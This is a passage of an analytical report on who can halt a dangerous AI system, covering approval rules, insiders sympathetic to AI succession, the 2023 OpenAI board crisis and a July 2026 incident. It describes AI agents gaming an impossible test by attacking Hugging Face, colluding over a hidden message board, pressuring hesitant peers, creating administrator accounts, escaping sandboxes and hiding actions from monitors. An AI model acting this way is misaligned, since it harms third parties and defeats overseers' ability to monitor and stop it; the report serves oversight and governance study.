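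The effect of a change in opinion, the *M* of the earlier formula, depends on how common sympathy already is. Suppose again that every sympathiser would act, and that one of them makes a single request. Without an approval rule, a rise in sympathy from 1% to 2% adds 23 percentage points to the chance that somebody can release the weights. With a randomly chosen approver, it adds only about one point, as the counterargument predicts. But a rise from 5% to 6% adds less than half a point without the rule and one point with it. The increase without the rule is so small because the company almost certainly had a sympathiser already. At that level, the rule still makes the company far safer, but a small change in insiders' opinions matters slightly more with the rule than without it.

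### Why colleagues are not independent

All of this assumes that insiders form their opinions independently. But colleagues read the same essays, go to the same parties and recommend their friends for jobs, so a team with one sympathiser is probably more likely to have a second. A single event, such as a model's convincing plea for its life, could also sway many people at once.

Suppose that the 100 people work in five teams of 20, and that five of them are sympathisers, all on one team. The company-wide share is still 5%. If one sympathiser makes a request and the approver comes from her own team, the chance that the approver also sympathises is 4 in 19, or 21%. If the request needs two approvers and both come from her team, the chance that both sympathise is 3.5%, which is 14 times the 0.25% we would get if each approver independently had a 5% chance of sympathising. If the approvers come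 from other teams, the chance is zero.

A company can't easily stop its staff from thinking alike, but it can require an approver from a different part of the organisation. However, someone from another team may not understand the request well enough to know when to refuse it. The Air Force insisted on both competence and separation, which is easier to achieve when many people have the same training than when only a handful of specialists understand the system.

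Secrecy helps the company. Because the view is taboo, an employee who asks around for allies risks being reported if she misjudges even one colleague. The figures that assume sympathisers can find each other therefore describe the company's worst case, unless its culture is tolerant enough that people discuss the view openly. The remarks that Sun and Vox heard were made at social events, sometimes to journalists, which suggests that some circles are already that tolerant.

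### Approving an action and blocking a halt

A rule that prevents one person from acting alone can also let one person block a decision to halt a model. Suppose a halt needs the consent of five people, each of whom again has an independent 5% chance of being a sympathiser. The chance that at least one of them is a sympathiser, and could therefore block the halt, is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%.

The number of people involved matters less than how many of them have to agree:

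| Rule for ordering a halt | Chance that sympathisers among the five could block it |
|---|---|
| All five must agree | 22.6% |
| Any three can order it | 0.1% |
| Any one can order it | About 1 in 3 million |

People other than sympathisers might also object. An executive may refuse because the halt would cost too much money, and a cautious engineer may want better evidence first. Counting these people, the chance that someone objects when all five must agree would be well above 22.6%.

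Letting any one person order a halt also has a drawback. If each of the five had a 2% chance per year of stopping a model without good reason, the company would face a 9.6% chance of at least one needless halt a year. That could be expensive, and dangerous for customers who relied on the model for urgent work. But the company can restart a model it stopped by mistake, whereas it can't recall weights once they are released. That is a good reason to require several approvals to release weights or weaken a safeguard, but only one to stop a model.

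Restarting a stopped model should count as a risky action that needs more than one person's approval. Otherwise, one person could immediately undo another's decision to stop it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It then reviewed the research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. This is the right order, since a broad stop takes one decision and each exception then needs its own approval.

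OpenAI has since built the same difference into its software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system the company announced in November. Before a research job can use a model as an agent, which takes actions by itself, the researcher must link the job to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. Every time the job needs output from the model, the software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A single termination request blocks the job, and the block takes full effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, no job gets any output until it recovers.

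Under this design, a sympathetic engineer cannot veto a termination. She could choose not to send a termination request, but someone else could still send one. This account relies on OpenAI's own description, and no outsider has published a test of the system. Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI says it has other ways to take down the models its customers use.

### Executives and AI systems as approvers

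None of these rules does much to restrain the people who write them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lets executives and several senior staff propose changes, which the legal department oversees. The company presents important changes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight" and publishes them within 30 days of making them. It is unclear from this whether the committee could reject a change before it took effect. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that Google DeepMind's governance section is thin and that the company relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

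OpenAI's board committee may have real power over the models themselves. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the company's restructuring, the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval that includes halting a model's release. That doubt is reasonable because outsiders can't tell how strong the right is unless the committee uses it against the executives' wishes. Staff acting together can also overcome formal powers like this, as OpenAI's staff did against its board in November 2023.

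The Air Force can't relax its rules so easily. A U.S. Air Force (2024) instruction on nuclear weapons requires any change in the safety rules to follow a set procedure, and the rules apply "even during war". A commander may deviate from a rule in an emergency but can't rewrite it for convenience. A law could hold an AI company's executives to something similar by requiring several approvals for access to weights and making it an offence to remove that requirement. Legislation already has some influence over these rules, since OpenAI wrote its framework partly to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. The control half of the counterargument therefore depends partly on the political half. As long as approval rules are mostly voluntary, they bind engineers much more tightly than executives, and only voters and legislators could change that.

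Companies have also begun to involve AI systems in these decisions. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. OpenAI described in an earlier post how GPT-4 suggested which access permissions an employee needed, though people still made the decision. AI has more authority in OpenAI's Control Room system, where another model watches each frontier model during training and can order a stop itself, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI credits this monitor with catching a model that had contacted an outside chatbot in September.

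Letting an AI order a stop is much safer than letting it approve a risky action. If an AI monitor stops a harmless job, a researcher loses some time. If it misses a dangerous one, people and other safeguards may still catch the problem, unless the company has come to rely on the monitor alone. But if an AI wrongly approves the release of a model's weights, people may have no later chance to object.

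AI approvers are also less independent of each other than any group of friends could be. Suppose, again for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would make it approve a misaligned system's requests. If two copies of that model act as the two further approvers, the chance that both approve is still 5%, because either both have the flaw or neither does. With two independent people it was 0.25%. Using models from different companies would help, but less than it might seem if the models were trained on similar data. As AI takes over more of the research, there will probably be more requests than people can read, and companies will be tempted to let AI handle more of the approvals. An engineer's opinion of humanity's future would then matter less to each decision, and so would her ability to refuse.

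## OpenAI's staff against its board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but nearly all of the company's staff had threatened to quit, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The dispute was about whether the board could trust Altman, not about stopping a dangerous model, but a board that ordered work on such a model to stop would depend on its staff in the same way.

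### What the board could do and why it acted

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2023 the nonprofit's board was still the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities", as OpenAI (2023) put it when announcing the dismissal. A majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Microsoft had pledged to invest $13 billion but had no vote.

The board had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several departures left the board without a majority friendly to Altman. The outside directors then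 asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, using a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

More evidence came out in May 2026, when a jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Toner testified that there was no single cause but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, Fortune (2026) reports. McCauley spoke of repeated crises and said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, had supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

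All four had taken part in the events, and three of them had voted to dismiss Altman. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. The firm found a breakdown of trust but concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The jury rejected Musk's case because he had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

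### From dismissal to reversal

The directors voted on Thursday 16 November to remove Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Around noon on Friday they told him on a video call, announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that day in support of Altman, but the board did not reverse its decision.

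On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers drew up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. It would also have bought those employees' stakes in OpenAI, at a cost that one of OpenAI's founders estimated at about $25 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. That weekend the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and that the talks went no further.

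OpenAI's executives were also turning against the board. At one meeting, Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the whole executive team would quit if they did neither. Sutskever testified that when executives warned OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit created to benefit humanity could take that position, but the argument was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs depended on the company.

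Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire them, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there, Fortune (2023) reported.

In their letter, published on Monday, the staff called the directors "incapable of overseeing" OpenAI and warned that they might join Altman at Microsoft, which had promised jobs for everyone, according to Personnel Today. It was eventually signed by 745 of about 770 employees (97%), including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The other three directors could still outvote him, but Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

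The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board, as did Bret Taylor, a former head of Salesforce, who became chairman. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman agreed to the investigation.

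Nobody had legally overruled the board. According to Luciano-Adams in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026), Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. They could have refused and kept legal control of a company with almost no staff. Voters had no part in the outcome, and a little more public support for the directors probably would not have changed it.

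### Why the staff signed

Some staff were loyal to Altman. Brockman and the three researchers resigned before Microsoft offered them anything. Others had a large financial interest in his return. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, and Fortune called the sale "as good as dead" without him. In interviews by Business Insider, relayed in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, one employee admitted that Altman was "not the best CEO" but said that millions of dollars were at stake.

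People also signed to save the company. Sutskever testified that this was why he changed sides, and that he hadn't been worried about losing his own shares. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing the world for superhuman AI, told the jury that "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate" was for Altman to return, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. She feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

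Several current and former employees told Business Insider that the letter's threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, and some said they had felt pressure to sign, Wccftech reports. Nobody knows how many signers were bluffing or felt pressured, because the most candid remarks are anonymous.

There is no evidence that successionism was among these motives. Campbell's testimony is evidence against it, as she said that worry about AI safety led her to help undo the board's decision. Insiders can therefore weaken a check on an AI company without wanting AI to replace anyone, even if they worry about AI.

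### Where the leverage came from

A single resignation would have achieved little. The company's president and three of its leading researchers left on the first day, and the board still didn't reinstate Altman. It gave way after hundreds of employees threatened to leave together, with jobs available at Microsoft. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's return and said he was trying to stabilise OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Other investors also had influence through the staff. Fortune pointed out that these investors' threat to abandon the share sale gave employees a reason to leave unless Altman returned.

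The approval rules that guard a model's weights are meant to stop one employee acting in secret, so they offer no protection against hundreds who openly refuse to work. If a board halted a model and the staff moved to a company that already had the technology, they could resume the work there. Nadella had boasted in 2023 that Microsoft had "the people", "the compute" and "the data" it needed.

A law that halted the same work at every company would remove most of this leverage, because the staff would have nowhere in the country to continue it. The case therefore weakens the control half of the counterargument but partly supports the political half. Toner and McCauley drew a similar conclusion in *The Economist*, where they argued that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024).

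### Whether a few successionists could use this power

A 5% minority of OpenAI's staff in 2023 would have been about 38 people. If the board would give in only when half the staff threatened to leave, those 38 would need nearly 350 colleagues to join them. They would probably struggle to recruit them if they gave their real reason, because most of their colleagues seem to reject it.

But a mass threat needs most of the staff to sign, and they don't have to share a motive. OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter out of loyalty, self-interest and fear. A successionist who wanted to resist a halt could talk about share prices or China getting ahead, without ever mentioning AI replacing humans. If enough of her colleagues opposed the halt for their own reasons, she would benefit from their collective power.

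A minority could also matter by signing first. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 38 of 770 employees will sign whatever happens and the rest will sign once they see 30 names. All 770 then sign. If only 25 will sign unconditionally, the letter stops at 25 names, so an increase in unconditional support from 3% to 5% of the staff raises the total from 25 signatures to 770. Real people vary much more in how many names they need to see, but the employees who felt pressure to sign in 2023 suggest that some signatures did depend on others.

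A small change in insiders' views would therefore usually have little effect on a revolt, but it could have a very large effect if the staff were close to a tipping point. Even then, the first signatories would only be prompting a majority who were already willing to act. If most employees thought a halt was necessary, they could refuse to sign, or refuse to work on the model at all.

### When staff asked for restraint

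AI company employees have also organised in favour of restraint. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison noted that it had 1,324 signatories by early August. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, who had been on opposite sides of the 2023 dispute. Sutskever now ran his own company, and Pachocki, who had resigned in support of Altman, was OpenAI's chief scientist.

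The letter's one request, quoted by SmarterX, was for Washington to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Some headlines described this as a call for a slowdown, but it would make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to one. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that the world might need to slow AI's advance "at some point in the future".

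The letter had few traceable effects. Amodei and Altman both supported slower development in September, but by then Jacob Coxon's resignation had drawn far more attention to the danger. By the start of December there was still no binding federal law on frontier models, only the voluntary White House accord.

The letter also applied much less pressure than the one in 2023. Its signatories did not threaten to leave, and they asked a government for help rather than demanding that their employers give something up. Even if all 1,134 had worked at OpenAI, they would have been only a quarter of its 4,500 employees. The companies could endorse the letter without giving up much, and Altman was already saying publicly that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

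Staff have sometimes asked for more. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies signed another letter, which urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for work that Anthropic had refused to do under looser limits, so agreeing to the request could have cost them business.

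Employees' financial interests make it harder to organise for a halt than against one. In 2023 employees could protect the value of their shares by signing the letter, whereas a long halt would probably reduce it. Some insiders accept such a loss. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, left OpenAI, he gave up his equity to avoid being bound by its exit agreement. But people who leave one at a time can't take part in any future staff revolt. After OpenAI closed its two long-term safety teams in 2024, about half of Campbell's team left the company, which presumably made the remaining staff less likely to demand caution.

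### What has changed at OpenAI

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new directors. Campbell testified that she had worried because the board's new members lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested another who later joined, though he said the board could have ignored him. He told the court that he had mostly proposed business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety."

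In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit received 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%, but Taylor testified that the nonprofit's board still controls the company. Musk's lawyer objected that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve the new structure. Voters elect both officials, which gives the public an indirect role it didn't have during the five days in 2023.

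The board could presumably still dismiss Altman, and the staff could still revolt. But a rescue like Microsoft's would be much harder to arrange. OpenAI has nearly six times as many employees as in November 2023, and by May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion. If the staff's stakes had grown in line with the company's value, Microsoft's $25 billion plan would cost almost $250 billion. Several rivals could each hire some of the staff, but they would have to move quickly. Employees who still hold shares from 2023 also have much more money to lose now, so they have more reason to resist a decision that threatened the company.

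A repeat is less likely, mainly because the present board has less reason to confront Altman. For the same reason, the board is less reassuring as a check on him. If the directors did order a halt, their best chance of keeping the staff's support would be to explain why. The 2023 board was reluctant to say what Altman had done, even to the executives and the chief executive it had just appointed. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Employees might react very differently if they saw records of a model copying itself to outside servers than if they heard only that their boss had not been candid.

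## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and who could stop it

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were responsible. Because both companies later published detailed timelines, the incident is the best available measure of how quickly insiders and the public can act against a misaligned system.

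The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a piece of software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test worked so that they could cheat on it. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) concluded that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things".

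### Warnings from May to July

An OpenAI team saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been unauthorised access to the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

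On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and discovered that the agents were using a message board. They still advised that the test did not need to stop, as OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report. A week later the agents overloaded and crashed a software service they shared. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, cancelled the agents' passwords and had a rebuilt version running within hours. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

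Staff either didn't know what their colleagues had seen or thought the risk was small. Nothing in this account suggests that they wanted to stop the agents and lacked permission. But OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so the division of authority may also have been vague.

OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this attack. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and the people who received the 27 June alert let the test continue.

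### How long each step took

Hugging Face noticed the attack with help from AI software that sorts security alerts. It cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, about two days after they first obtained secret credentials from its servers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on a single part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several groups of servers. Most of this happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes on any day.

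Hugging Face's engineers could defend their own servers, but they couldn't switch off the agents because they had no access to the model and didn't know whose it was. This report counts the engineers as part of the public, although they have much more expertise than most people. After the engineers shut the agents out, agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm that day at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account.

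OpenAI still didn't know that it was dealing with the Hugging Face attack. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them, which is how OpenAI discovered that it was the attacker.

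Shutting down the model took longer still. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had stopped all work involving the model's family, and it had restricted access to their weights. It ended all training and use of the main model responsible on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. OpenAI owned these models, wanted to stop them and met no known resistance from its staff, yet it needed ten days to find every version that was running.

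| Who acted | Starting point | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents first obtain its credentials, 11 July | Cuts off their access, 13 July | About 2 days |
| OpenAI | Attack begins, 11 July | Identifies its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI | A team sees the first signs, late May | Begins stopping the tests for good, 19 July | Nearly 8 weeks |
| OpenAI | Alarm, 19 July | Begins stopping the tests, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
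| OpenAI | Alarm, 19 July | Shuts down the last known version, 29 July | 10 days |
| US Senate | OpenAI admits its role, 21 July | A senator opens an inquiry, 9 September | 50 days |
| California | OpenAI admits its role, 21 July | Attorney general issues a subpoena, early October | About 10 weeks |

Insiders therefore acted much faster than governments once they understood what was happening, but they took most of the summer to understand it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Meeting these targets would have cut the delay on 19 July from five and a half hours to about one, and the Control Room system announced in November should make the final step almost immediate. Neither change would help much if staff again misread a warning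 as harmless.

### An attack without a human ally

Neither OpenAI nor METR identified anyone who knowingly helped the agents. OpenAI wrote that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR was not looking for accomplices, since it had agreed with OpenAI on questions about the models' instructions, reasoning and behaviour. But the agents evidently did not need an accomplice. Hugging Face users had left working passwords in public view. OpenAI's staff had given many agents the same credentials, set them impossible tasks, left the best monitoring off and let the tests continue.

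A sympathiser could have done some of these things on purpose. If one of the people on call on 27 June had wanted the agents to succeed, she could have given the same advice OpenAI received, and her colleagues would probably have taken it for an honest mistake. There is no evidence that anybody did this, but carelessness can have the same effect as sympathy.

Carelessness also changes how much insiders' opinions matter. Suppose an honest employee wrongly lets a dangerous test continue half the time, while a sympathiser always does. If one percent of the staff become sympathisers, the chance of a wrong decision rises from 50% to 50.5%. If honest employees make this mistake only 2% of the time, the same change raises the chance from 2% to almost 3%. The increase is about twice as large in the careful company, so insiders' views about humanity's future matter more once a company has fixed its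 ordinary failures, which OpenAI had not done in July.

The agents did help each other. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but believed it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some refused. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission.

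The attack shows the danger of letting AIs approve each other's actions. The agents had invented their own approval system, with holds and vetoes, and used it mostly to coordinate the attack. The system also sometimes restrained them. For example, when one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited the others to object, another agent told it not to.

Rules requiring several people's approval did little to stop the agents either, because such rules apply to employees who ask for access, and the agents took it without asking. During the cleanup, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created for themselves.

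However, these agents were trying to pass a test, whereas a model trying to survive a halt would have more use for a human. An employee could warn it that investigators were coming, or move its weights somewhere they wouldn't look. The July attack shows that a misaligned system can do serious damage without an ally, but it gives us much less evidence about how useful an ally would be once people were trying to switch the system off.

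### What outsiders could find out

For five days after Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the public knew that an AI had attacked the company but not which AI or whose. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without being able to name a suspect. It had also struggled to investigate, because the leading companies' models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, which their safety filters could not distinguish from a real attack. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that after OpenAI came forward on 21 July, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had not acted maliciously.

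In its first public account, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The most damaging facts emerged later, in the technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August, more than a month after admitting its part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on that report. People could criticise OpenAI for ignoring warnings mainly because OpenAI had disclosed them.

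METR and Redwood's report, published the same day, was more independent but still depended on OpenAI. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could study, which excluded the sightings in May, and the investigation didn't cover the company's response to the attack. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. It also admitted that some of its judgement calls reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

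The Australian government heard even later. On 18 June OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not report it to the government until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. Even if all Australians had wanted the agents stopped during those weeks, it would have made no difference, because they had no way of knowing about the access.

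Outsiders discovered some incidents themselves. Hugging Face found the attack on its servers before OpenAI did. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, found agents apparently from OpenAI trying to hack into a Department of Education website. The agents failed, and OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt. But a victim or researcher usually sees only part of an incident. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and many of them may not have known about it before then.

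The political half of the counterargument therefore depends on insiders being willing to talk about incidents. An employee worried about the share price can keep an incident quiet as easily as a successionist can.

### What governments did

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September. He asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He called it "reckless" for OpenAI to have continued testing after detecting rogue behaviour and complained that the company had held back important details. A Democratic senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models' risks. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that Jacob Coxon's resignation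 from Anthropic that week, two months after the attack, was part of the reason for their concern.

Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI was by then asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including a duty to report incidents. A reporting duty would have helped with the Medicare case if it had covered foreign governments and set a short deadline.

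At his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for harm their faulty products cause, as other manufacturers do. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and safeguards. He also warned that agents now act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

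On the same day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. Australia also held a hearing. All of these proceedings collected information without stopping a model.

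### Why OpenAI paused and why it resumed

OpenAI's own decisions temporarily halted some of its training. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It said it tightened its safeguards that summer because of the attack and the abilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The pause came before the wave of public alarm in September, so that alarm can't have caused it. Embarrassment may have played some part, since Hugging Face had made the attack public and it was hard for OpenAI to ignore.

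The second pause is harder to interpret. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. In one case, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Condon reports that hours later the company announced a pause in training its latest models. Lawmakers were already pressing it to slow down, and the order of events makes it look as if OpenAI gave in to them.

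The dates of the pause suggest another cause. OpenAI later said that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That would put the start of the pause on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot that day. OpenAI would then have begun the pause five days before it told the public about the government websites. An internal alarm seems to have caused the pause, while outside pressure may have affected when and how the company announced it.

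The stated reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, also came from internal tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. No outsider could have known this about an unreleased model, so the public could not have asked for the decision. But OpenAI also had to consider that releasing the model might lead to another incident, which would have been very damaging with a Senate hearing two days away and an election five weeks off.

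Public pressure probably made OpenAI readier to act on bad news from its own tests, though we can't tell from the evidence by how much. In June, staff learned that agents were behaving in ways nobody had authorised, and they let the test run. In September, after one agent gained limited access to the internet, the company paused the training of all its most capable models. The public was paying far more attention by then, but OpenAI had also been through the July attack, written new rules and built more dangerous models, any of which could have made it more cautious.

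Pressure had much less influence on when OpenAI started again. It resumed training the day after the Senate hearing, on its own judgement, and did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. It also said it had found no easy route to the internet that would have let agents hide from its monitors.

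That was partly reassuring, but outsiders could not confirm it. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that a trial review they had carried out earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

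California has gone furthest in trying to give outsiders a say. In September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the attack, and at the start of October he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He has since sued the company. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports his claim that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. No court has ruled on that claim. If Bonta wins, companies will have a strong financial reason to stop a test like the one in June, whatever the staff on call think about it.

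## How the speed of AI progress changes the answer

In July 2026 OpenAI began stopping a dangerous test within hours of the final alarm, while the Senate took 50 days to open an inquiry. That gap would hardly matter if people had years to halt a dangerous system after discovering the danger, but if they had only a few weeks, the outcome would depend almost entirely on insiders. Two well-known scenarios, one fast and one slow, show how much the speed of AI progress can change the answer.

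### The response window

The response window is the time between the first evidence that a system must be halted and the point after which halting no longer works. Before the public can bring about a halt, somebody has to disclose the danger, enough people have to pay attention, a government has to decide, and officials have to enforce the decision. The public's response time, *R*, is therefore

*R* = disclosure time + attention time + decision time + enforcement time.

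If the window for halting an AI system is longer than the public's response time, public opinion can decide what happens. If it is shorter, insiders decide, and the public matters only through rules made earlier, such as a law that already requires companies to stop a model caught trying to escape. If it is shorter than even the insiders' response time, nobody can halt the system, and only earlier precautions help.

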